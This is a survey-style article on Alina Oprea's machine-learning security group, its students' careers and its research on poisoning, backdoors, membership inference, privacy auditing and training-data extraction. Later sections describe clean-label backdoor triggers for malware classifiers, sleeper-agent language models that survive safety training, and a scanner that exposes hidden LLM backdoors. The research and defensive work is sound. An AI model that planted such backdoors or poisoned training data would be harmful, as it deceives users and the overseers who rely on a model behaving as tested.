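# Alina Oprea's students and collaborators in machine-learning security

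## Oprea's research group and where its members went

Alina Oprea is a professor of computer science at Northeastern University in Boston. She studies the security of machine learning, including how attackers can make a trained model fail or leak its training data and how to defend against them. According to her own page, she received a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2007 for a thesis on cryptography for storage systems, then spent nine years as a research scientist at RSA Laboratories, the research arm of a security company. There she first wrote papers on protecting files in the cloud and later on searching company network logs for signs of a break-in, which is already a machine-learning problem involving an adversary. She joined Northeastern in autumn 2016. She directs its Network and Distributed Systems Security Lab (NDS2) with Cristina Nita-Rotaru, and spent the 2022–23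 academic year on sabbatical at Google Research.

### Poisoning, backdoors, evasion and membership inference

Attackers can interfere with a machine-learning model during training, when an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples, or afterward, when the model processes new inputs. One possible target is a program that classifies software as harmless or malicious.

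In data poisoning, an attacker changes the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Many models need regular retraining on outside data, which makes this easier. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) give the example of VirusTotal, an online platform where security firms collect evidence of new threats and attackers can submit evidence of their own.

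A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a word, a visual pattern or a particular set of feature values. A malware detector with a backdoor would detect ordinary malware as reliably as before but classify any file with the trigger as safe. Testing is unlikely to expose the backdoor because ordinary test files lack the trigger. Poisoning is a common way to plant a backdoor, but someone who controls the training code can also plant one.

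In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a trained model and leaves the training data untouched. For example, the attacker might pad a malicious file with harmless content until the detector classifies it as safe.

In membership inference, the attacker tries to work out whether a given record was in the training data, without changing the model's behaviour. If a model was trained on the patients of one specialist clinic, learning that someone's record was included can amount to learning their diagnosis. Abascal, Berrios and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning*, describe the risk from these attacks alone as subtle, but add that an accurate attack is often a necessary step towards extracting whole training examples from a model. They also extend membership inference from single records to whole tasks. If a photo-tagging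 model is trained on data from many people's phones, with each person as one task, their attack can be used to infer whether a particular person's data was included, and it can succeed even with photos of that person that the model never saw.

Oprea has also helped settle this vocabulary outside the university. In 2022 she published an article on poisoning with Anoop Singhal and Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). She then wrote NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning with Vassilev and others. The taxonomy is a public reference that names and sorts the attacks and the known defences.

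### A worked example: poisoning a regression model

*Manipulating Machine Learning* is the earliest paper on Oprea's list that she wrote with her student Matthew Jagielski, and it shows how poisoning works in a setting simple enough to follow on paper. The model is linear regression, which predicts a number $y$ from a list of features $x$ by the formula $f(x,\theta)=w^\top x+b$. Training chooses the parameters $\theta=(w,b)$ that minimise

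$$\mathcal{L}(D,\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i,\theta)-y_i\bigr)^2+\lambda\,\Omega(w).$$

The first term is the mean squared error. The second penalises large weights, and different penalties give common versions of regression, such as ridge and LASSO.

The attacker in the paper wants predictions to get worse across the board, as in a denial of service. (An attacker who wants particular mistakes and normal behaviour otherwise, as with a backdoor, could use the same mathematics, but Jagielski and colleagues leave that case for later.) The attacker may add a limited number of points to the training set and may give them any values within the normal range of the data. What remains is to choose the points, and this is an optimisation problem with another one inside it:

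$$\max_{D_p}\; W(D',\theta_p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta_p\in\arg\min_{\theta}\,\mathcal{L}(D_{\mathrm{tr}}\cup D_p,\theta).$$

In the inner problem, the victim trains a model on the clean data $D_{\mathrm{tr}}$ together with the poison $D_p$. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses $D_p$ to maximize the resulting model's error $W$ on clean data $D'$.

Moving a poison point changes the trained model, so the attacker needs to know how $\theta_p$ responds to each small move. For linear regression, the attacker can work this out from the fact that the gradient of the loss is zero at the end of training. Requiring it to stay zero as the poison point moves gives a system of linear equations whose solution is the derivative the attacker needs. The attack then shifts each point in the direction that raises the error, retrains, and repeats until the error stops rising.

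Much of this method came from earlier work. Battista Biggio of the University of Cagliari, a co-author, had pioneered optimised poisoning of a type of classifier in 2012, and the baseline attack adapts a 2015 method that he also helped write. The new paper extended the method to regression and exploited a difference between the two settings. Earlier attacks set a poison point's label once and left it, because a classifier's labels come from a fixed list. In regression the answer $y$ is a number, so the attacker can tune it along with the features.

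Jagielski and colleagues also built a much faster attack that needs only query access to the model and an estimate of the training data's mean and covariance. The attacker draws points from a normal distribution with that mean and covariance, pushes the features to the extremes of their range, and uses the model's predictions to set $y$ to whichever extreme does more damage. On house-price data, this took about a tenth of a second, against 337 seconds for the optimised attack on ridge regression. The faster attack usually did somewhat less damage than the optimised one.

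The experiments used records of 5,700 patients on the blood thinner warfarin, loans from the Lending Club platform, and 1,460 house sales. To make the datasets comparable, the researchers cut each to 1,400 records and trained on a third of them. At the highest poisoning rate, 20%, the attacker added roughly a hundred points to fewer than five hundred clean ones. In the worst case, the model's error rose to 155.7 times its clean value. The gain over the older attack varied widely. It was a factor of 6.83 for LASSO on the house data but only about 1.4 on the loans, where a linear model already fitted badly and so had less accuracy to lose.

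With 20% poisoning, LASSO's predicted warfarin dose changed by at least 139% for half the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth. The paper describes some of these figures as averages, but they are quantiles, so each is the minimum change for the stated share of patients. At 8% poisoning, the median change was 75%. These figures compare the predictions of two models. No patient received such a dose, and a doctor or a simple range check might well catch a tripled prescription.

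The paper's defence, TRIM, is based on the idea that a poisoned point does little harm if it lies close to the line that fits the other points. Given a mix of $n$ clean points and $p$ poisoned ones, TRIM fits a model to $n$ points picked at random, measures how far every point lies from that model's prediction, keeps the $n$ closest, and fits again, repeating until the loss stops falling. The procedure must end because each round before the last lowers the loss and there are only finitely many subsets to choose from. In practice it took a few dozen rounds at most.

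TRIM kept the error within 1% of the clean model's in the ridge and LASSO experiments and ran in about 0.02 seconds. Older methods from robust statistics did badly because they were designed for random noise and outliers, and these poison points resemble the real data. On the house data with ridge regression, one standard method, Huber regression, left the error more than three times as high as with no defence.

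A theorem also bounds the error of the best possible solution to TRIM's problem. With $p$ poison points, $n$ clean ones and $\alpha=p/n$, that solution's error on at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the clean points is at most $1+\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the clean model's loss. For one poison point to every five clean ones, that factor is 1.25. The guarantee holds however the attacker picks the points, but it covers only the global optimum, and TRIM may stop at a local one. TRIM also takes $p$ as an input, which a real defender would have to guess. The attacks in the experiments were aimed at an undefended model, so the 1% figure doesn't show how TRIM would fare against an attacker who knew about it.

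Others soon took up the problem. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, of the Fraunhofer institute for applied security near Munich, introduced a new black-box attack and tested a new defence on 26 datasets in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020). Oprea returned to it with Jialin Wen and others in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020), which covers attacks and defences for linear models.

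### Ullman and Nita-Rotaru

Jonathan Ullman, one of two Northeastern colleagues who recur throughout the group's papers, is a theorist of differential privacy, the study of mathematical limits on how much one person's record can change what an algorithm outputs. He belongs to Boston-Area Data Privacy, a group at Boston University, Harvard and Northeastern that studies the foundations of the subject. He is thanked in the 2018 paper for discussing poisoning attacks, and by 2020 he was a co-author of the group's first privacy audit, an experiment that attacks a training algorithm to test how private it is in practice. His part in the later work matters for the question of credit, because a successful attack provides little evidence about a privacy guarantee until someone has worked out what success rate the guarantee allows.

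Nita-Rotaru's background is in distributed systems and network security. According to Northeastern University's profile of Oprea, the lab the two run together builds "distributed systems and network protocols that achieve security, availability, and performance". Nita-Rotaru had already worked on poisoning before Oprea arrived at Northeastern, in a 2014 paper on attacks against systems that analyze the sentiment of documents. She was Jagielski's second adviser and now co-supervises Georgios Syros. Many of her papers with Oprea concern learning distributed across a network, where an attacker may control some of the machines or the links between them.

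### The students and their posts

Five people have finished doctorates with Oprea since she came to Northeastern, and seven more appear on her roster as current students.

| Student | Doctorate | Co-adviser | First position | Present position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew Jagielski | 2021 | Cristina Nita-Rotaru | Google Research | Anthropic |
| Talha Ongun | 2023 | none | CrowdStrike | Senior engineer, CrowdStrike |
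| Giorgio Severi | 2024 | none | Microsoft | Senior AI safety researcher, Microsoft AI Red Team |
| Alesia Chernikova | 2024 | none | Network Science Institute, Northeastern | Postdoctoral researcher, same institute |
| Lisa Oakley | 2025 | none | Proof Trading | Quantitative researcher, Proof Trading |
| John Abascal | since 2021 | Jonathan Ullman | | Doctoral student |
| Harsh Chaudhari | since 2021 | none | | Doctoral student on the current roster |
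| Ethan Rathbun | since 2023 | Chris Amato | | Doctoral student |
| Evan Rose | since 2023 | none | | Doctoral student |
| Georgios Syros | since 2023 | Cristina Nita-Rotaru | | Doctoral student |
| Sae Furukawa | since 2025 | none | | Doctoral student |
| Luze Sun | since 2025 | none | | Doctoral student |

Jagielski probably moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in the summer or early autumn of 2025, although affiliations on papers can lag behind the facts. A June 2025 paper by Abascal and colleagues lists him at Google DeepMind, as does his own page, though its latest news item dates from December 2023. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, October 2025) lists him at Anthropic and notes that he did the work while at Google DeepMind. Most of his published work since the doctorate therefore comes from his years at Google, some of it written with Oprea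 and much of it without her.

Chaudhari lists his doctorate as running from 2021 to 2026, with a thesis on the impact of poisoning attacks. He spent part of 2024 and 2025 as a student researcher at Google DeepMind in London. It is unclear whether he has graduated. His Northeastern University page and Oprea's roster both still list him as a doctoral student, although the roster has been updated to include a postdoc's departure in 2026. Neither lists a first job for him.

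Severi began working in industry well before he finished his doctorate. According to his résumé, he developed backdoor attacks on malware classifiers at the security company FireEye in the summer of 2019, and spent the summers of 2021 and 2022 with Microsoft's machine-learning red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find their weaknesses. Microsoft now lists him as a member of its AI Red Team who focuses on poisoning and long-term memory, and he co-authored the company's research on a scanner for backdoors in language models. Ongun also did part of his doctoral research at a company, working at Microsoft Research on how to detect intruders who use a computer's own legitimate commands. Severi's summer at FireEye and Ongun's internship at Microsoft Research each led to a 2021 paper with Oprea, so both companies contributed to results that her publication list might suggest were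 the university's alone. On an older Northeastern University page, Oprea also names the Army Research Lab, Toyota and FireEye as funders of her work on attacks against machine learning.

Chernikova stayed in academic research. She works on responsible AI and network science at the Network Science Institute with Tina Eliassi-Rad, with whom she had co-authored work during her doctorate. Her doctoral work included models of how malware spreads and FENCE, a method for evasion attacks on security classifiers. Oakley, whose doctorate applied formal verification to security and differential privacy, now works on predicting trading volume and controlling information leakage in US share trading.

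Some people who contributed substantially to the papers are not on the list of doctorates. Stanley Wu joined Oprea and Ullman's privacy research as an undergraduate and co-authored two of its papers on membership inference and data leakage. He is now a doctoral student at the University of Chicago under Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng. Simona Boboila, a staff research scientist in Oprea's group, co-authored many of the papers on network defence, including several with Ongun, Chernikova and Severi.

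## Jagielski, Ullman and the testing of privacy guarantees

Ullman studies differential privacy, in which a number called epsilon limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one record. Researchers normally obtain epsilon by proof. In 2020 Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea used data poisoning to check it by experiment, and by 2023 Jagielski and Oprea were each working with Google researchers to make such experiments require less computation.

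### Epsilon and DP-SGD

Take a training algorithm $A$ that uses some randomness, so that it produces a slightly different model each time, and two datasets $D_0$ and $D_1$ that differ in one record. The algorithm is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outcomes $O$,

$$\Pr[A(D_0)\in O]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D_1)\in O]+\delta .$$

The term $\delta$ allows for rare failures and is usually tiny, such as 0.00001. If $\delta$ is zero, no outcome can be more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely with a given record as without it. An attacker who starts with even odds on whether the record was in the data can guess right at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ of the time. This limit is 73% at an epsilon of 1, 88% at 2, 98% at 4 and 99.97% at 8. If the datasets differ in $k$ records, the factor grows to $e^{k\varepsilon}$, a property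 called group privacy.

Small values of epsilon reduce a model's accuracy. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, cite results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, where the best accuracy at an epsilon of about 1 was 60%. Accuracy above 80% required an epsilon of about 8, which guarantees very little privacy if the true leakage is close to that limit.

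The usual way to train a model privately is DP-SGD. Ordinary training takes a small batch of examples, computes a gradient for each one (the change in the model's parameters that the example calls for), and moves the model accordingly, many thousands of times. DP-SGD shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length $C$, which is called clipping, and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to $C$. With batch $B$ of size $b$, gradients $g_i$, learning rate $\eta$ and noise multiplier $\sigma$, one step is

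$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta-\frac{\eta}{b}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in B}\mathrm{clip}_C(g_i)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\Bigr).$$

Clipping limits how much one example can change the model, and the noise hides a change of that size. A proof uses the amount of noise, the number of steps and the share of the data in each batch to give an upper limit on epsilon. By 2020, better proofs had lowered that limit more than a thousandfold for the same algorithm, so it was reasonable to hope that the true value was lower still.

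### The 2020 audit

A proof gives an upper bound on epsilon, and a successful attack gives a lower bound. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020), Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea compared their approach to cryptanalysis, where attempts to break a cipher can't prove it secure but do inform how people design and use it.

1. Take a dataset $D_0$ and make $D_1$ by replacing $k$ of its rows with copies of a poisoned point.
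2. Train $T$ models on each dataset.
3. Run a test on every model that guesses which dataset it came from, and count how often the test gives one chosen answer for each group. Call the true rates $p_0$ and $p_1$, with $p_0$ the larger.
4. Replace the observed rates with cautious ones, a lower limit $\hat p_0$ and an upper limit $\hat p_1$, and compute $\varepsilon_{LB}=\ln(\hat p_0/\hat p_1)/k$.

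The last step follows from group privacy, which would keep the two rates closer together if the algorithm's epsilon were smaller than $\varepsilon_{LB}$. The cautious limits come from the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to bound a probability from a count of successes.

Suppose the test uses one poisoned point and is perfect over 500 trials, with 500 hits out of 500 on one side and none on the other. The researchers wanted 99% confidence, which leaves a 0.5% chance of error for each limit. A true rate $p$ produces 500 hits in a row with probability $p^{500}$, which falls to 0.5% at $p\approx0.9895$. So $\hat p_0$ is about 0.9895, $\hat p_1$ is about 0.0105, and the floor is $\ln(0.9895/0.0105)\approx4.54$, the highest that 500 trials can establish. More copies of the poisoned point make it easier to detect, but dividing by $k$ offsets some of the gain, and with eight copies the highest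 possible floor from 500 trials is 0.57.

The attack also needs a good poisoned point, and ordinary backdoors turned out to be poor ones. In logistic regression, a simple classifier, the gradient from a poisoned point $x_p$ with label $y_p$ is $\ell'(w\cdot x_p+b,\,y_p)\,x_p$. A standard backdoor makes the first factor large by giving the point a badly wrong label, but clipping cancels this by cutting the whole gradient back to length $C$. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, a backdoor with a white square in the corner gave a floor of at most 0.11 against a model trained with clipping and no noise. Such a model has no finite privacy guarantee, so the attack missed nearly all of the privacy loss.

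Clipping limits how far an example can push the model, so the researchers worked on the direction of the push. A clean example's gradient points along its features, so if the clean data hardly vary in some direction, they hardly move the model that way, and a small, steady push along it stands out. The attack, ClipBKD, uses a singular value decomposition to find the direction in which the data vary least. It creates a poisoned example by scaling a vector in that direction to the length of a normal example and giving it the label that the model considers least likely.

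One test used a small neural network trained on Purchase-100, a dataset of shopping records, with a proven epsilon of 4. ClipBKD gave a lower bound on epsilon of 0.46, while membership inference gave 0.04. Across all the datasets and models, ClipBKD's lower bound was between 2.5 and 1,500 times as high as membership inference's.

The true epsilon in that example could be anywhere from 0.46 to 4, because a weak attack and an over-cautious proof would both leave such a gap. Jagielski and colleagues concluded only that better proofs could not bring another thousandfold improvement, since most of their floors were within about a factor of twelve of the proven ceiling. They also found that the floor depended on the models' starting parameters, which the proofs ignore. On Fashion-MNIST, again with a proven epsilon of 4 and with the tightest clipping, the floor was 0.89 when every model started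 from the same parameters and 0.08 when each started from the usual random ones. They reported the best result from four values of $k$, so the confidence in that result is somewhat below the 99% that holds for each value alone.

Parts of the method already existed. In 2019, Ma and colleagues had presented differential privacy as a defence against poisoning, because if one record can't change a model much, neither can one poisoned record. The same year, Jayaraman and Evans had attacked DP-SGD with membership inference to compare versions of differential privacy. The paper was new in using poisoning to measure privacy and in designing a poisoning attack that still works when gradients are clipped. It lists its authors by contribution, with Jagielski first, Ullman second and Oprea third.

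### From thousands of training runs to one

Each figure in the 2020 audit took 2,000 training runs for each value of $k$: 1,000 to set the test's threshold and 1,000 to do the counting. That is practical for a network with 32 neurons in its hidden layer but not for a large one. Jagielski, by then at Google, worked on two papers that reduced the number of runs needed.

*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) audits DP-SGD with only two training runs. The 2020 method treats the algorithm as a black box and has to see an event many times to estimate its probability, which is difficult when the guarantee concerns events about as rare as $\delta$. Because the noise in DP-SGD is Gaussian, an auditor can estimate the centre and spread of the distribution from common values and calculate how often extreme ones occur. The auditor can also observe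 every step of training, so a single run supplies many measurements.

In 2021, Nasr and a different group of co-authors had shown that the proven epsilon is nearly exact if the attacker chooses the entire training set. The 2023 audit found the same on ordinary datasets if the auditor sees every update. This largely settled the 2020 question for that kind of attacker, because it showed that the proven epsilon is close to the actual privacy loss. The method also exposed bugs in private-training code that earlier audits had missed. Jagielski was the sixth of eight authors, and neither Oprea nor Ullman was among them.

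The second paper, *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023), reduced the number of training runs needed to one. The auditor prepares many test examples, known as canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training the model, the auditor scores each canary by how strongly the model seems to have learned it. The auditor then guesses that the highest scorers were included and the lowest were not, and may decline to guess about the rest.

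It isn't obvious that this is legitimate. If 5,000 canaries change together, group privacy only limits the leakage to 5,000 times epsilon, which is useless. The way out is that the coins are independent. Even someone who knows the finished model and all the other coins can guess the remaining one correctly with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, if $\delta$ is zero. So over $r$ guesses, the number of correct ones can't tend to exceed the number of heads in $r$ tosses of a coin with that bias:

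$$\Pr[\text{at least } v \text{ correct}]\;\le\;\Pr\Bigl[\mathrm{Binomial}\bigl(r,\tfrac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}\bigr)\ge v\Bigr]+O(\delta).$$

Too many correct guesses rule out a small epsilon, and flipping many coins in one run reveals nearly as much as doing many runs with one coin each. In an idealised case with 10,000 guesses, of which 98.2% are right, the method gives a lower bound for epsilon of 3.87, when the true value is 4. Others had tried testing many examples at once, but they had to assume that the guesses were independent. Steinke and colleagues proved that the method is valid without that assumption.

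On CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries, their lower bounds on epsilon were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 for proven values of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Accuracy at an epsilon of 8 was 76%, against 78% without the audit. These results come from a strong auditor, who sees every training step and inserts artificial gradients. An auditor who can only add pictures and look at the final model gets much lower bounds, and adding more canaries eventually weakens the result, because the model can't memorise them all. Some of the gap between the lower bounds and the proven values comes from the auditing method. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that the one-run bound isn't tight even for the Gaussian mechanism, which adds Gaussian noise to a sum. Researchers are still trying to close the gap, for instance in *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), which cites the 2020 audit and both Google papers.

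During her sabbatical at Google, Oprea worked on the same problem with a mostly different group. Pillutla, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML*, still train many models but run several tests on each. They draw canaries at random from one distribution, which makes them statistically interchangeable, so a model trained with $K$ canaries yields $K$ tests. Their confidence limits adjust to the correlation between those tests. For the Gaussian mechanism, this cut the number of trials by a factor of 4 to 16; reaching a floor of 0.85 took 4,096 trials, compared with 65,536 for a single canary. On real data the average reduction was smaller, a factor of 2.3 with poisoned examples and 3.0 with random gradients. The poisoned examples came from a version of ClipBKD that draws from several low-variance directions.

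In *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, Andrew, Kairouz, Oprea and colleagues (2023) studied models trained across many people's devices, where each device sends in an update but keeps its data. Repeating such a training run can be nearly impossible. The researchers add fake devices, called canaries, that each send an update in a random direction. In a space with millions of dimensions, two random directions are almost exactly at right angles. If the final model aligns with a canary's direction, that is evidence that the canary took part, and the strength of the alignment across all the canaries gives an estimate of epsilon. The null case needs no extra training, because the cosine between the model and an unused canary follows a known bell curve with variance $1/d$ in $d$ dimensions.

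They tested this on a word-prediction model with 4.1 million parameters, trained on posts from 341,000 users of the programming site Stack Overflow. Adding 1,000 canaries lowered the model's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

| Proven epsilon | Estimate from all updates | Estimate from final model | 95% floor from final model, by a modified 2020 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 382 | 1.97 | 1.11 |
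| 100 | 89.4 | 1.18 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 2.69 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

The estimate of 382 exceeds the proven limit of 300, so these estimates are not lower bounds. Andrew and colleagues write that a low value means this particular attack fails, which is reassuring only to the extent that the attack is close to the best possible. Still, the large difference between the middle columns suggests that someone who sees only the finished model learns far less than someone who watches it being trained. The standard proofs assume an attacker who watches the training.

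### Proven and audited epsilon in 2026

The size of the gap now depends mostly on what the auditor can see and do. Modi and colleagues report that audits have come within about 30% of the proven value in a broad range of settings, including some where only the final model is visible. Particular attacks can still fall well short, as when ClipBKD gave values of 2.93 on CIFAR-10 and 3.46 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, against a proven epsilon of 10.

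Both numbers dropped to 0 when Modi and colleagues changed the training to regularly discard the examples with the most extreme gradients. This removed 8 to 10% of the training data on those two datasets and kept the same proven epsilon. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy went from 71.0% to 70.9%. A floor of 0 doesn't mean perfect privacy, because ClipBKD works by inserting an outlier, and a filter that discards outliers may defeat the test without protecting an ordinary person any better. Modi and colleagues accept that stronger tests may be needed. They also warn that two common reporting shortcuts, which they used themselves for comparability, can inflate audited values, so 2.93 and 3.46 are not strict floors.

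The other 2026 result is more worrying. In *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue that many proofs and audits analyse a slightly different algorithm from the one people run, because these analyses leave out the division by batch size, the $1/b$ in the formula above. When that divisor depends on the number of records, one extra record changes it, which slightly changes the scale of the noise on every parameter. The change is hard to see in one parameter, but an attacker can measure it many times in a model with many parameters.

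Wang and colleagues audited single training steps in four published methods, three of them built on Opacus, Meta's library for private training. In all four, the leakage exceeded the claimed guarantee. The audits required so much computation that they were limited to small datasets, where one record has the most effect. An earlier bug report on Opacus had judged the difference negligible for large datasets, but Wang and colleagues dispute this for recent versions. If they are right, some published values of epsilon are too low, and an audit that models training in the same incomplete way would not detect the error.

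### Making models leak more

Ullman and Oprea also worked together on attacks that don't test a proven guarantee. In SNAP (2022), Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues used poisoning to learn facts about a training set as a whole, such as what share of its records belong to some group. The attacker adds records from that group with a wrong label. The rarer the group is in the clean data, the more the poisoned records outweigh the clean ones and the more the model's confidence shifts. The attacker can work out the group's share from the model's answers, or find out whether the group was present at all. Jagielski was a co-author, and the attack improved on an earlier one by Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues.

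Chameleon (2023), by Chaudhari, Severi, Oprea and Ullman, applies a similar idea to membership inference when the model returns only a label, with no confidence score. Models label many records correctly whether or not they trained on them, so a correct label doesn't reveal membership. The attacker therefore adds mislabelled copies of the target record to the training data, just enough that a model trained without the real record gets it wrong and a model trained with it gets it right. The attacker has to choose the number for each record, because too many copies would make both models wrong.

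The attack on shared representations by Abascal and colleagues does without poisoning. It looks at how a model encodes several samples from one person as lists of numbers, and checks whether those lists vary or line up in the way typical of people in the training data. The theory behind it uses a simple stand-in, the average of $N$ samples from each of $T$ people in $d$ dimensions. When the person was included, the attacker's test statistic has an expected value of

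$$\frac{d}{T}\Bigl(\bar\sigma^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\Bigr)$$

if the attacker holds actual training samples, and $\frac{d}{T}\bar\sigma^2$ with fresh samples from the same person. Here $\bar\sigma^2$ measures how much people differ from one another and $\sigma^2$ how much one person's samples differ. The first term is the trace left by the person, and the second is the trace left by the particular samples.

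In practice the second kind of trace was far stronger. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the attack detected 61.2% of the people in a set of celebrity photographs when it had training samples and 2.9% when it had fresh ones. For Stack Overflow users the figures were 98.5% and 8.2%. The difference nearly vanished when each task was a topic instead of a person. At a false-alarm rate of about 14%, the attack detected 87% of topics with training posts and 85.9% with fresh ones. Clipping during training did not stop the attack. Abascal and colleagues suggest user-level differential privacy as a possible defence. Jagielski took part only as an adviser.

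### Memorised text

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues, including Jagielski and Oprea, had OpenAI's GPT-2 generate 600,000 passages of text. They used membership inference to pick out 1,800 that the model had probably memorised, and confirmed that 604 came from its training data. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some of the text appeared in only one training document. The paper showed that people could extract training text from a language model just by querying it. Carlini led the work, and most of the twelve authors were not at Northeastern.

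By 2025 researchers had turned to the later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, reason and refuse harmful requests. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero and colleagues, including Jagielski, gave models little more than the marker that opens a user's turn. That marker appears mostly in these later stages, and the models responded with text close to the examples used there. The team compared meaning instead of exact wording, and estimated that matching strings would have missed at least nine-tenths of what they recovered. They then trained another model on the recovered data and regained a meaningful part of the original's performance, so this kind of leak is a commercial concern as well as a privacy one. Oprea was not an author. Severi and his colleagues at Microsoft have since used the same tendency to search models for hidden backdoors.

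## Severi, Chaudhari and hidden behaviour planted in models

SNAP and Chameleon used poisoning to make models leak private facts. Severi and Chaudhari have also studied how poisoning can plant hidden behaviour in models. Severi started with malware detectors and moved on to language models. In recent papers, Chaudhari attacks language models through the data developers use to fine-tune them.

### Backdoors in malware classifiers

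Severi presented early results from his summer at FireEye in 2019, with Jim Meyer and Scott Coull of FireEye. The full paper, *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020), appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2021, with Oprea as the last author. FireEye also sponsored the Northeastern side of the work.

A good malware classifier needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, and security companies often get them from open platforms such as VirusTotal. VirusTotal labels each file by running several antivirus engines on it, so an attacker can supply files but can't choose their labels.

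The attacker therefore poisons harmless files by setting a few features of some ordinary programs to chosen values and submitting the programs. The engines correctly label them harmless, and a classifier trained on them learns to treat those values as a sign of harmless software. Later the attacker gives a piece of malware the same values. Researchers call this a clean-label attack because every label in the training data is correct.

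The hard part is choosing the trigger. The main experiments used EMBER, a public dataset that describes each Windows program by 2,351 numbers. Severi and colleagues chose among them with SHAP, a method for explaining a model's predictions. SHAP splits the model's score for a file $x$ into a contribution from each of its $M$ features:

$$\text{score}(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{j=1}^{M}\phi_j(x).$$

A positive $\phi_j$ pushes the score towards "malware" and a negative one towards "harmless". Adding up the sizes of a feature's contributions over many files measures that feature's overall influence.

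The researchers built triggers in two ways. The "independent" strategy takes the most influential features and gives each a value that is common but not strongly associated with either class, so a small number of poisoned files can change what the model learns. The "combined" strategy starts with the feature and value most typical of harmless software, discards every file that lacks that value, and repeats the search on the remaining files. The resulting trigger is a combination that some real programs already have, which helps the poisoned files blend in.

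With an eight-feature trigger and 6,000 poisoned files (1% of the training set), the best independent attack cut the classifier's accuracy on triggered malware from 100% to an average of under 3%. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1%.

Those figures are for an attacker who can edit any feature. In a real Windows program, most of the 2,351 features are hard to control, and the researchers' editing tool could reliably set only 17, which made the attack weaker. In the runs they used to test defences, again with 1% poisoning, the classifier still detected 56% of triggered malware under the independent strategy and 83% under the combined one.

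The best defence was an isolation forest, an algorithm that flags unusual data points. Against the independent strategy, it removed all 6,000 poisoned files, along with about 11,500 harmless ones, and accuracy on triggered malware returned to 99%. Against the combined strategy, it found only 204 poisoned files, though that strategy's trigger was fairly weak and let through about one malicious file in six. The researchers also gave the defence an advantage by running it on the 32 most influential features, where they knew the attacker would be working. On the full feature list, it found about 1% of the poisoned files.

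The attacker also has to know which features the victim's classifier uses, and the malware has to keep working after the edits, which it did in 61–66% of the cases where the tool could apply the trigger. Similar attacks worked on classifiers for PDF files and Android apps.

Other researchers had already planted backdoors in image classifiers, some of them with clean labels. Severi and colleagues developed a way to find triggers for any type of model that works from a list of features, and showed that an attacker could put those triggers into working programs.

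### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft's AI Red Team published a scanner for backdoors in language models. Blake Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Bullwinkel and Severi contributed equally, and all six authors work at Microsoft. Severi first interned with the Red Team in 2021.

The scanner is meant for someone who has downloaded a model and knows neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour. Further training does not reliably remove such behaviour. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built backdoored models, which they called sleeper agents, and found that standard safety training did not remove the backdoors. A defender also cannot try every phrase, because language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens.

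The team narrowed the search using three properties of backdoored models, which Microsoft calls signatures. The first concerns attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token in a text draws on the others. When the trigger is present, its tokens draw mostly on one another, and the rest of the prompt draws little on them. The model's output also becomes more predictable, especially if the attacker trained it to give one fixed response.

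The second signature is that backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones, and often leak them in their output, including the trigger.

The third is that part of a trigger often activates the backdoor. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the original trigger drew out harmful responses. A scanner can therefore succeed without recovering the exact trigger.

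The scan has four steps:

1. Give the model only the text that its chat format places before a user's message, and collect 510 outputs at different sampling settings.
2. Group the outputs by the short runs of characters they share, and join the commonest fragments in the largest group into longer strings.
3. Cut those strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, place each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keep the ten with the lowest scores.
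4. Check whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour sharply. If one does, report a backdoor.

The score in the third step, for a candidate $x$ and a set of prompts $P$, is

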